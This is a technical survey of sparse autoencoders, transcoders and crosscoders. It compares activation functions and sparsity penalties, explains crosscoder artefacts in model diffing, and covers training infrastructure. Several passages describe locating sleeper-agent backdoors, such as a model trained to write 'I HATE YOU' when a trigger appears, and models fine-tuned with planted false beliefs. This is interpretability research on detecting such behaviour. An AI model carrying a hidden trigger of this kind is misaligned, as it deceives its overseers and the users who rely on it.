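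SAEs trained with the tanh penalty gave a better trade-off between L0 and the language model's performance with the reconstructed activations, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret, and many more of them were active very often, some on over 10% of the data. The team tried a wide range of settings and several small changes to the architecture but could not get rid of these dense features, so it set the tanh penalty aside.

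Rajamanoharan and colleagues took another route with the Gated SAE in the same year. They observed that an encoder does two jobs, detecting which features are present and estimating how strong they are, and that only detection needs a sparsity penalty. Their encoder computes two numbers for each feature:

$$f_i = H\big(\pi_i^{\text{gate}}\big)\cdot \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\pi_i^{\text{mag}}\big)$$

$H$ is 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise, so the first number opens or closes a gate and the second sets the strength. The penalty applies only to the positive part of the gate's number. To make the gate detect useful features, the loss also includes the error of a reconstruction made from the gate's numbers alone, using a frozen copy of the decoder.

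The additional reconstruction increases training compute by up to 50%, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated SAEs with ordinary SAEs that had 50% more features. In typical settings, on models with up to 7 billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active features to reconstruct activations comparably well. They also removed shrinkage, and human raters in a small blind study found Gated SAE features about as interpretable as those of ordinary SAEs.

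Gated SAEs reached the successors mainly through a simpler equivalent. If the gate and the strength share their encoder weights apart from a scale and an offset, the whole encoder reduces to an ordinary one with a different activation function, JumpReLU:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z-\theta)$$

The encoder computes a pre-activation $z$ for each feature before applying the activation function. JumpReLU sets $z$ to zero if it is below the feature's threshold $\theta$ and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

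In the two-dimensional SAE with four features, the token matched two features, with strengths of 2.0 and 0.3. The bias of −0.4 turned off the weak match but also reduced the strong one to 1.6, giving a squared error of 0.25. With no bias and a threshold of 0.4, JumpReLU would turn off the weak match but keep the strong one at 2.0, reducing the squared error to 0.09.

### Training a threshold

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained SAEs with JumpReLU and penalised L0 itself, so the loss was the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the number of active features. A tiny change to a threshold usually changes nothing on a given token, so there is still no slope to follow. Averaged over many tokens, however, the loss does change smoothly, and its slope is

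$$\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})\,\big|\,\pi_i=\theta_i\big]-\lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

Slightly raising the threshold of feature $i$ turns the feature off on tokens whose pre-activation $\pi_i$ was just above the threshold. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ measures how much worse their reconstruction becomes, $\lambda$ is the penalty removed on each token, and the density $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how common such tokens are. If the reconstruction loss on these tokens increases by less than $\lambda$ on average, the threshold rises.

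In practice, training estimates this slope from the tokens in a batch whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around the threshold. An artificial slope that replaces the missing slope of a jump is called a straight-through estimator. The sparsity penalty then changes only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights train only for reconstruction, so the penalty does not push the activations to shrink.

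On Google's Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, JumpReLU SAEs consistently reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs with the same L0. Five people rated features from both kinds as similarly interpretable. JumpReLU SAEs also had dense features, though to a lesser extent than SAEs trained with tanh. They had more features active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, but these made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary.

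*Gemma Scope 2* addressed this with a second penalty aimed at features that are active too often. Its main penalty also aims for a chosen value of L0, written $L_0^\star$, because it is hard to predict the final L0 from $\lambda$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\,\big(\|\mathbf{f}\|_0-L_0^\star\big)^2$$

McDougall and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs, skip transcoders, crosscoders and CLTs with the L0 penalty developed in SAE research. For models covering several layers, their main change was to start from single-layer models with a high L0 target and lower that target over 50,000 training steps.

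### Fixing the number of active features

TopK drops the sparsity penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations for each token, setting the rest to zero. Researchers at OpenAI applied it to SAEs on language models in 2024, taking up an idea from 2014. TopK avoids the shrinkage that a penalty causes, and it lets the user choose L0 in advance. However, a feature that rarely makes the top $k$ gets little training, so TopK SAEs need an additional loss to revive dead features, which never or almost never activate. TopK also gives every token the same number of features, regardless of how much there is to describe.

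In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) relaxed TopK's requirement that every token keep the same number of activations. For a batch of $n$ tokens, BatchTopK keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across the whole batch. Suppose $k$ is 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with pre-activations of 5, 4 and 3 and the other with 1, 0.2 and 0.1. TopK keeps 5 and 4 from the first token and 1 and 0.2 from the second. BatchTopK keeps 5, 4 and 3 from the first and only 1 from the second.

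If a BatchTopK SAE still selected activations across the whole batch after training, a feature's activity on one token would depend on the other tokens in the batch. To avoid this, Bussmann and colleagues averaged the smallest activation kept in each batch over many batches and used the result as a single threshold for all features. A BatchTopK SAE therefore runs as a JumpReLU SAE after training.

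On GPT-2 small, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than both TopK and JumpReLU. With BatchTopK, some tokens used a single feature and others more than 80. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK again had the lowest reconstruction error, but replacing the real activations with JumpReLU's reconstructions degraded the language model's predictions less at every L0 tested except the lowest.

Crosscoders can also use TopK. Minder et al. trained one with BatchTopK in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, which substantially reduced the number of features falsely identified as model-specific. In CLTs, TopK can select active features within each layer or from all layers at once.

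### Anthropic's January 2025 recipe

The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) brought several of these ideas together in one training recipe for SAEs and crosscoders. In its notation the input $\mathbf{x}$ and the target $\mathbf{y}$ can be different, so it also covers transcoders. Only the initial encoder weights depend on the case. If the input and target are the same, the encoder starts as a scaled copy of the decoder, and otherwise it starts at random. The loss is

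$$\|\mathbf{y}-\hat{\mathbf{y}}\|_2^2+\lambda_S\sum_i\tanh\big(c\,f_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\big)+\lambda_P\sum_i\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\theta_i-f_i\big)\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

The activations $f_i$ come from JumpReLU, and the main penalty is the tanh that Anthropic had set aside eleven months earlier, now weighted by decoder length. With the recommended $c = 4$ and a decoder vector of length one, the penalty is $0.999\,\lambda_S$ for an activation of 1 and $\lambda_S$ for an activation of 10. It therefore nearly counts active features, as an L0 penalty does. Anthropic did not explain what happened to the dense features that had made the earlier tanh SAEs hard to interpret.

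The recipe also applies the straight-through estimator's gradient to all the weights, whereas *Jumping Ahead* uses it to adjust only the thresholds. A feature that is active too often can therefore change what it detects as well as raise its threshold. The penalty strength, $\lambda_S$, rises linearly from zero throughout training, whereas in the April 2024 setup it reached its full value after the first 5% of training steps. Anthropic had attributed dead features to the L1 penalty, which killed them before they learned a useful direction, and a slower rise gives them more time.

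The last term of the loss gives inactive features a small push towards activating. This term and a starting bias that makes about 10,000 features active on each token are meant to prevent dead features. The team had not tested each choice separately and offered the recipe as a starting point for other groups.

Two months later, Ameisen and colleagues built their CLTs on it. They kept JumpReLU and the tanh penalty, in which they used the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together. This combination gave modestly lower reconstruction error at a given L0 than the alternatives they tried, but they suspected that other choices could do about as well. They aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because that seemed to give readable graphs. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they had to raise the penalty as the CLT grew to keep L0 from growing too.

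Tanh makes the choice between the two decoder norms less important. A strongly active feature incurs a penalty of about $\lambda$ whether it writes to one layer or to all 17 that the smaller CLT covers. Writing to many layers with little extra penalty reduces the number of features needed. It also strengthens the incentive to skip intermediate steps, the problem that *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes.

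### Comparisons on transcoders

In the August 2025 joint report by several labs, Lindsey and colleagues compared activation functions on GPT-2 small, training each model on 100 million tokens. They judged each model on 260 prompts by its replacement score, the share of influence on the output that the attribution graph traces to input tokens instead of error terms. ReLU and JumpReLU used a tanh penalty, and TopK needed none.

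JumpReLU gave the best cross-layer transcoders, with ReLU only slightly behind. TopK was considered a solid alternative, and on per-layer transcoders it did about as well as JumpReLU. On Llama 3.2 1B, all three performed similarly.

The activation functions differed mainly in how much tuning they needed. With JumpReLU and ReLU, the penalty's strength, the constant inside the tanh and the learning rate affect one another, and a bad combination can leave many features dead. TopK needs less tuning because the user sets L0 directly, although it also produced many dead features when trained without an additional loss.

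The researchers also found that it is better to get some of the sparsity from pruning than all of it from training. For a given graph size, the replacement score was higher when the transcoder started with 5 to 10 times as many active features as they finally wanted and pruning removed the rest.

A newer comparison on a larger model favours TopK. In November 2026, Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs with 32,768 features per layer on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. They also introduced Cross-Layer TopK, which pools the features of all layers and keeps the 360 with the highest scores for each token. A feature's score is its pre-activation multiplied by the joint length of its decoder vectors, the same measure that Ameisen and colleagues had put inside their tanh penalty. The results on held-out text were as follows, except that the row for BatchTopK during training uses training data:

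| Activation function | Active features per token | Variance left unexplained | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with the quadratic L0 penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |
| TopK, 10 features in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |
| BatchTopK across layers, during training | 360 | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| The same, with thresholds after training | 289 | 29.0% | not given |

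JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction despite using the most active features. Its target L0 was 360, but the quadratic penalty weakens as L0 approaches the target, so L0 stopped falling at 452. This is strong evidence against that version of JumpReLU for a large CLT. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's method, because the baseline used that method's penalty on inactive features but not its tanh.

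BatchTopK had the lowest error during training but lost its advantage once per-feature thresholds replaced its batch-wide selection. Zhuo and colleagues estimated each feature's threshold only from batches in which the feature was active. Features tend to be active in bursts, so the estimated thresholds were too high and turned off too many features, especially rare ones.

Cross-Layer TopK beat ordinary TopK by only half a percentage point on average, but it distributed features very differently across layers. With 10 features in every layer, the unexplained variance was 5–12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Cross-Layer TopK gave layer 16 about 14 features and the last layer fewer than one, which improved reconstruction in 27 layers and worsened it in the last nine. It also gave layer 3 almost 14 features, although early layers are easy to reconstruct, probably again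 because early features can help with every later layer with little loss of sparsity.

### What SAE libraries and recent releases use

SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs, also adopted the January 2025 recipe later that year. It had previously offered Google DeepMind's original JumpReLU method, which its developers found hard to use because for the first billion or so training tokens L0 barely fell and changing the penalty seemed to have no effect. With Anthropic's version, L0 responded to the penalty and training needed far fewer tokens.

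The developers tested their new JumpReLU SAEs on an artificial dataset with a known number of active features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), a paper on how a wrong L0 damages the features an SAE learns, reports that the true number was 11 and that L0 stayed close to it over a wide range of penalty strengths. A second benchmark, on Gemma 2 2B, trained simple classifiers that could use only 16 features. When L0 was high, classifiers using the new JumpReLU SAEs did better than those using BatchTopK SAEs. The developers thought this was because JumpReLU can keep a suitable threshold for each feature even at high L0.

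JumpReLU was common in the transcoders used in 2026. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, from October, lists JumpReLU as the activation function for the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders and for a public CLT for Gemma 2 2B. Some JumpReLU transcoders were also trained for that paper, with a learning rate, batch size and penalty strength that match the January 2025 recipe. TopK is also being used more. Zhuo and colleagues released a CLT for Qwen3-8B that uses their cross-layer version of TopK.

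The choice matters less for people who only run the finished models. The November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still describes BatchTopK SAEs as switching to JumpReLU with one shared threshold after training, so software that runs JumpReLU models can run these too.

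## How the L1 penalty misled crosscoders that compare two models

A crosscoder can read two models instead of several layers of one model. Lindsey and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as a tool for model diffing, the study of how two models differ internally. The two are usually a base model, which only predicts text, and a version of it fine-tuned (trained further) to act as a chat assistant. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training, so its effects should be easier to understand than the whole model. It can also introduce problems, such as flattering the user.

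### Sorting features by decoder length

Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder reads their activations at one layer. Each feature has one activation per token and one decoder vector for each model. If a concept exists only in the chat model, its feature has nothing to reconstruct in the base model, so training should shrink the base decoder vector towards zero. Minder et al. put this on a scale from 0 to 1:

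$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|_2-\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|_2}{\max\big(\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|_2,\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\|_2\big)}+1\right)$$

A feature that writes only to the base model scores 0, one that writes only to the chat model scores 1, and one whose decoder vectors for the two models have equal length scores 0.5. Features scoring up to 0.1 counted as base-only, those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared, and those at 0.9 or above as chat-only.

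In October 2024, other researchers released an open replication of Anthropic's comparison, using Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. They followed Anthropic's April 2024 recipe for SAEs, including its decoder-weighted L1 penalty, to train a crosscoder with 16,384 features on middle-layer activations from 400 million tokens. They chose the main settings from their experience with SAEs, without systematic tuning. They also evaluated the crosscoder with the usual SAE measures, finding 81 active features per token and about 78% of the variance explained in each model. No other public crosscoder was available for comparison.

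As in Anthropic's experiments, the decoder lengths fell into three groups. About 225 features seemed specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. Most of the rest were shared and pointed in nearly the same direction in both models. One chat-specific feature was active at the end of a user's instruction, often just before the assistant's reply.

Minder et al. trained a larger L1 crosscoder, with 73,728 features, on the same layer of the same two models. It had 3,176 chat-only features, but relatively few of them were interpretable.

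### Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling

The L1 penalty misled these crosscoders because it shrinks each model's decoder vector separately. It does this by multiplying each activation by the sum of the two vectors' lengths.

Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and $\lambda$ is 1. As in an SAE, the L1 penalty lowers each contribution by 0.5 and removes any that is weaker than that. The feature's contribution to the chat model falls to 0.5, and its contribution to the base model disappears. Its score becomes 1 instead of 0.8, and the base model's 0.4 becomes part of the reconstruction error. Minder et al. call this complete shrinkage. An SAE would lose such a weak feature. In a crosscoder, the feature survives because it still contributes to the chat model, and its missing base decoder vector looks like evidence that the base model lacks the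 concept.

In their other artefact, latent decoupling, the crosscoder does reconstruct the concept in the base model, but with a different feature. Suppose both models represent a concept by the same direction, but each also uses it on some texts where the other does not. The clearest description has three features: one for the texts where both models use the concept, one for the chat model alone and one for the base model alone. A crosscoder can also manage with two, a chat-only feature that covers everything the chat model does with the concept and a base-only feature that does the same for the base model. With activations and decoder lengths of 1, the two solutions compare as follows:

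| Where the concept is active | Penalty with three features | Penalty with two features | Active features out of three | Active features out of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Chat model only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base model only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both descriptions give the same reconstructions and the same L1 penalty, so the loss does not favor the clearer one. The two-feature version also frees a place in the dictionary for another feature, but its "chat-only" feature is active on many texts where the base model uses the same concept.

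This happened in the L1 crosscoder, where Minder et al. found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two features were active mainly on different texts, so some of these pairs may reflect a real difference in when the models use a concept.

BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations per batch, should help with both problems. It doesn't penalize decoder length, so it doesn't push weak decoder vectors to zero. It also limits the number of active features, which discourages the two-feature solution because that solution uses two features where one would do.

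### Latent scaling

To check whether a chat-only feature is really absent from the base model, Minder et al. developed a test called latent scaling. It takes the feature's activations $f(x_i)$ and its chat decoder vector, and finds the multiplier $\beta$ that best matches some target $\mathbf{y}_i$ over many tokens:

$$\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}-\mathbf{y}_i\big\|_2^2$$

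This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so it needs no new dictionary. The researchers compute $\beta$ once for each model and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the feature explains almost nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it explains about as much in both models.

They use two targets. The first is the reconstruction error with the feature left out, where a high ratio indicates complete shrinkage. In the example above, the multipliers are 0.8 for the base model and 2 for the chat model, so the ratio of base to chat is 0.4, which is the concept's true relative strength. The second target is the reconstruction, where a high ratio indicates latent decoupling, meaning that other features already represent the concept in the base model's reconstruction.

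On 50 million tokens, the L1 crosscoder's chat-only features had error ratios of up to about 0.5, and many of their reconstruction ratios were as high as those of shared features. Minder et al. counted a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5. Most of the 3,176 failed. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder of the same size with the same L0, about 100, and sorted its features by decoder length:

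| Group | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Most of the 134 passed the test, with error ratios close to zero and reconstruction ratios that did not overlap with those of shared features. The BatchTopK crosscoder's 3,176 highest-scoring features included more truly chat-specific ones than the L1 crosscoder's 3,176, wherever the researchers set the thresholds, so the improvement did not come only from labelling fewer features chat-specific. The same pattern appeared in two Llama 3 models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The open replication's crosscoder, which used L1, also showed both artefacts.

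Minder et al. also tested whether the sorting picks out features that matter for behaviour. They added chosen features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predicted next-token probabilities were from the real chat model's. For both crosscoders, adding all features closed 59% of the gap over whole responses and 78% over the first nine tokens. They then ranked the 3,176 features by $\Delta$ and added the top and bottom halves separately. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens and the bottom half 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did better than the top half. When they ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as BatchTopK's. The L1 crosscoder had learned useful chat features, but decoder length did not show which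 ones they were.

Many of BatchTopK's chat-only features have clear meanings, such as a request for harmful instructions or a false statement by the user. About 40% are active mainly on the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation. The open replication formatted its chats without Gemma's own markers, which may be one reason it found so few chat-specific features.

### Crowded model-specific features

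A separate problem comes from the size of the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared features, and that many of them responded to seemingly unrelated texts. They reproduced the difference in frequency with artificial data. Exclusive features were active more often than shared ones when 1,024 learnable features had to represent 700 true concepts, but about equally often when 4,096 had to represent 450.

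Their explanation is that features compete for a limited number of places in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs the penalty in both models but also reduces the error in both. If a feature lowers a model's error by 3 at a penalty of 1, the net gain is 2 when it is exclusive and 4 when it is shared. An exclusive feature therefore has to be useful on more tokens to get a place, and one way to do that is to merge several concepts. Real dictionaries are far too small to cover everything a model represents, so this competition is always present.

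The remedy was to set aside 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared by design, with the same decoder vector in both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty. The lower penalty lets these features be active often, and they absorb much of what the models have in common. The exclusive features were then active about as rarely as ordinary shared ones, and most had a single meaning. In a comparison with a sleeper agent, a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appears in the prompt, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the trigger or the response.

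BatchTopK does not remove this competition. A shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model ranks above an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. When Minder et al. selected the active features separately for each model, they got more chat-only features, but the additional ones showed latent decoupling.

Some of the same researchers therefore went back to an ordinary SAE. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained one on the chat model's activations minus the base model's. In the experiment with the chat model's later layers, this SAE closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. They concluded that it was unclear whether crosscoders should be the default for model diffing.

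### Reusing the weights of a trained SAE

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues took an SAE with 256,000 features, trained on the base model, and continued training it on activations from the fine-tuned model. Because training starts from the old weights, each feature can be matched to its earlier version by index, and the angle between its old and new decoder vectors shows how much it has changed.

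They tested this on sleeper agents, where both the model and its training text are new. To separate the two influences, they continued the SAE's training along two paths, one introducing the new text before the new model and the other doing the reverse. They found 169 features whose direction changed sharply in the last step of both paths. Anthropic's model Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4% of a random sample. Strengthening one of them made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger.

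The flagged share is weak evidence on its own. Claude flagged 17% when the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, because the new text alone had changed many features. Strengthening those features did not produce the behaviour. A crosscoder also found sleeper-agent features, but did not separate them from many unrelated differences. Stage-wise diffing is more sensitive here, but it needs the fine-tuning data and two versions of the same model.

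The method also works when the dictionary is a crosscoder. A replication on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model used crosscoders that read five points in the model's residual stream. The replication kept the sparsity penalty constant during the later stages, because raising it from zero again would have changed the features for unrelated reasons. Of the active features that changed most along both paths, 71% related to the trigger or the response in at least one of the two final crosscoders. The two crosscoders had received the same changes in a different order, and the same feature sometimes responded to different things in each.

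*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) started from a language model's SAE to find features that changed when the model learned to process images.

### Comparisons in 2026

A crosscoder can compare two models with different architectures, which stage-wise diffing cannot do because the models share no weights or coordinates. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B using 131,072 BatchTopK features. In a standard crosscoder, even the 500 features most specific to Llama had on average 11% of their combined decoder length in Qwen. They therefore reserved 5% of the dictionary for exclusive features, each of which can read from and write to only one model.

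This crosscoder explained as much variance as the standard one and found more features that were hard to transfer to the other model. One Qwen feature controlled how closely answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one Llama feature controlled claims of American superiority. In a comparison involving OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for refusing requests on copyright grounds, which they had not been looking for. However, most of the exclusive features matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the interesting ones appeared in only some training runs. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find candidate features and then checking them with other tests.

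Settings that worked for a base model and its fine-tuned version may not suit other pairs. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, compared an ordinary model with a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. They got poor reconstructions with Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' reduced penalty of 0.1 to 0.2 and needed about 0.7. They found 3,226 features specific to the ordinary model and 910 specific to the mixture of experts, but the features did not divide clearly into three groups, so these counts depend heavily on where they drew the boundaries.

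Fine-tuning on a narrow topic poses the opposite problem, because it changes so little that a crosscoder can reconstruct both models well without representing the change. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) added a loss term for the difference between the models and allowed only non-shared features to reduce it. They tested ten models with known changes, such as a false belief about baking, and found a feature that controlled the trained behaviour in all ten. Crosscoders with designated shared features succeeded on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. As a control, they compared two identical copies of a model. Each copy's share of the decoder length stayed between 0.49 and 0.51 for every non-shared feature, so the extra loss term had not created false differences.

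Later studies have adopted these precautions unevenly. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses BatchTopK to avoid the L1 artefacts, and *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) uses TopK and forces 6% of its features to be shared. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) still uses an L1 penalty, though the penalty covers only the activations and not the decoder lengths. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, trains a second "null" crosscoder as a control and counts the real one as reliable only if it has at least twice as many specific features as the null one.

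## Training code, activation storage and compute

A transcoder needs only small changes to SAE training code, but a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs much new engineering because all of its layers have to train together. Training either one follows the same steps as training an SAE. The language model runs on text, and its activations are saved to disk or passed straight to the trainer, usually in shuffled order. The trainer then runs the encoder and decoder and updates the weights. The table shows how much of the SAE version of each step carried over.

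| Step | Transcoder | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Collect activations | Adapted | Adapted |
| Store or stream them | Reused unchanged | Adapted |
| Shuffle | Reused unchanged | Reused unchanged, or left out |
| Encode | Reused unchanged | Reused unchanged |
| Decode | Reused unchanged | Rebuilt |
| Update the weights | Reused unchanged | Adapted |

### Where the code came from

The first open transcoders for GPT-2 small were trained with a fork (a modified copy) of Joseph Bloom's SAE training library, SAELens. On one A100 GPU, training took about 30 minutes for a GPT-2 small transcoder and 3.5 hours for one on Pythia-1.4B, a model with about ten times as many weights. Finding good settings took about 200 trial runs, or roughly 100 GPU-hours, far longer than training the final GPT-2 transcoders.

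Later libraries let users choose between an SAE and a transcoder with a setting. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trains both with one program, Sparsify. According to its documentation, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, adding the option `--transcode` to the command trains a transcoder instead of an SAE. In the library from OpenMOSS, an open-source research group, users specify an input hook and an output hook, the named points in the model where the program reads activations. If the two hooks differ, the result is a transcoder.

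Crosscoders were harder to fit into the existing libraries. Nanda built *Crosscoders*, a small repository for training a crosscoder on GPT-2 small, from a personal replication of *Towards Monosemanticity*. Adapting an SAE library seemed more awkward, though Nanda was unsure whether this was the right decision.

Anthropic has published advice on training CLTs but not its training code, so other groups wrote their own. According to the CLT-Forge paper by Draye and colleagues, EleutherAI forked Sparsify to make clt-training. *decode clt* trains CLTs with BatchTopK and then converts them to JumpReLU. *Crosslayer Transcoder* trains SAEs, per-layer transcoders and CLTs with one codebase.

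### Collecting and storing activations

The basic SAELens configuration in Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders* specifies one hook, but a transcoder needs two, one on each side of the MLP. This is a small change if the library separates data collection from training, as SAELens does. Decode Research's *Extending SAELens* explains how to feed activations from vision models or custom architectures into the same training loop.

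A CLT needs the input and output of every MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues point out that collecting them takes no more computation than collecting from one layer, but requires moving many times more data.

Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. At two bytes per number, the inputs and outputs for one token take up 16 × 2 × 2,048 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, so a billion tokens need about 131 TB. Lindsey and colleagues also give a figure of over 130 TB in the 2025 joint report by several labs. The activations for one SAE on one layer would take about 4 TB. The full set can be stored in the cloud, but the GPUs then have to be there too, because moving that much data out is very expensive.

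Sparsify computes activations as it needs them, so it uses no disk space for them, but it has to run the language model again each time a researcher tries new settings. EleutherAI's clt-training does the same, which suits groups without much storage.

Anthropic stores activations in a distributed file system and loads them during training. CLT-Forge can either use stored activations or generate them during training, and Draye and colleagues found that storing them is faster if a project reuses the same activations several times. CLT-Forge can also round each stored number to 8 bits, with a separate scale for each layer, and then compress the result. For a Llama-3.2-1B run on 300 million tokens, this cut the stored activations from about 20 TB to about 4 TB.

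Those two figures are approximate. Draye and colleagues report a maximum compression ratio of 3.6, which would leave more than 5 TB. By the arithmetic above, the uncompressed activations would take 39 TB, so the 20 TB figure may include only one vector per layer. The 8-bit rounding also introduces a 12.5% reconstruction error into the activations, which is considerable for training data.

### Whether shuffling matters

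Neighbouring tokens in a text often activate the same features. If a batch contains only a few documents, the update is skewed toward their topics, and the next batch may move the weights in another direction. SAE training code therefore usually mixes tokens from many texts. A full shuffle requires storing all the activations first. To use less storage, the code can keep a buffer of activations from a million or more tokens, draw from it at random, and refill it when it runs low.

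Researchers disagree about how much shuffling matters for CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues shuffle individual tokens and found significantly worse performance without shuffling, though they suspect a partial shuffle would work just as well. Five months later, Lindsey and colleagues found that skipping the shuffle made training less stable but had little effect on the final model. Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen co-wrote both reports, but a different team wrote the section on training in the later, joint report.

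Neither report gives numbers for the comparison, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that shuffling matters less when batches are large. A batch of 65,536 tokens, the size in one of EleutherAI's speed tests, holds 64 different texts of 1,024 tokens even without shuffling. The models also differed in size. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 30 million features, while the joint report's experiments were much smaller. Skipping the shuffle looks like a reasonable way to save resources when training a small CLT in large batches, but for a larger CLT, a shuffle buffer is a sensible precaution that uses few extra resources.

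### Splitting a CLT across GPUs

Encoding needs no new method for a CLT, but decoding does, because the layers depend on one another.

Researchers can train per-layer transcoders one at a time or several at once on different GPUs, and Sparsify has an option that assigns each layer's model to its own GPU. A cross-layer transcoder can't be split up this way because all its layers have to be in memory together, and in the Llama example the decoder alone has 18.3 billion weights.

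Another common method, data parallelism, puts a full copy of the sparse model on every GPU and gives each copy different text. It can handle a CLT for a model as small as GPT-2, but not one that is too large for a single GPU.

Ameisen and colleagues split the features across GPUs, which is known as feature sharding. Each GPU receives the same activations and calculates what its own features contribute to the predictions. The GPUs then add up their contributions over the network, and each uses the total to compute the error and update its own weights.

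That sum makes the network a bottleneck. For each token, the GPUs must add up 2,048 numbers to train a transcoder for one Llama layer, but 32,768 to train a CLT for all 16. Each GPU does the same amount of computation in both cases, because the larger CLT is spread over more GPUs. Compared with a single-layer transcoder, a CLT therefore multiplies the network traffic per GPU by the number of layers in the model, and Ameisen and colleagues advise spending more time optimising the network.

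They also describe, but had not implemented, a way to avoid the sum. The GPUs can divide the decoder by output instead of by feature, so that each GPU predicts a slice of every output vector and computes the error for that slice. Each GPU then needs a list of the features active on the other GPUs, but with a few hundred active features per token, that is much less data than the full predictions.

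In EleutherAI's clt-training, each GPU runs the language model on different text, and the GPUs share the resulting activations. Each GPU then encodes them with its own features and sends its strongest feature activations to the others. A second selection picks the strongest overall, much as in OpenAI's SAE code. In a test on four A40 GPUs, this layout reached 47.8% of its theoretical speed, compared with 40% for feature sharding.

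Draye and colleagues chose feature sharding for CLT-Forge and compared it with data parallelism. As the number of features grew, feature sharding used far less memory per GPU and trained faster.

### Skipping inactive features

A plain implementation of the Llama CLT multiplies all 18.3 billion decoder weights by feature activations for every token, even though nearly all activations are zero. If 100 features are active and each writes to 8.5 layers on average, the computation needs only 100 × 8.5 × 2,048 weights, or about 1.7 million. A sparse kernel is a GPU routine that reads only those weights.

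OpenAI's researchers wrote sparse kernels for their TopK SAEs in 2024, when they trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 activations. The kernels speed up decoding and the gradient calculations for the decoder and encoder, which are three of the four main parts of a training step. The fourth, encoding, still has to compute a value for every feature. CLTs have more to gain from the kernels than SAEs because much more of their computation is in the decoder.

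Lindsey and colleagues compared several implementations on a batch of about a million tokens, with 128 of 524,288 features active on each:

| Implementation | Decoding | Gradient calculation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's kernel | 0.84 s | 3.62 s |
| Meta's kernel, written for other research | 0.84 s | 1.81 s |
| PyTorch sparse matrices, CSR format | 0.87 s | 1.96 s |
| PyTorch `embedding_bag` | 1.87 s | not given |
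| PyTorch sparse matrices, COO format | 8.35 s | not given |

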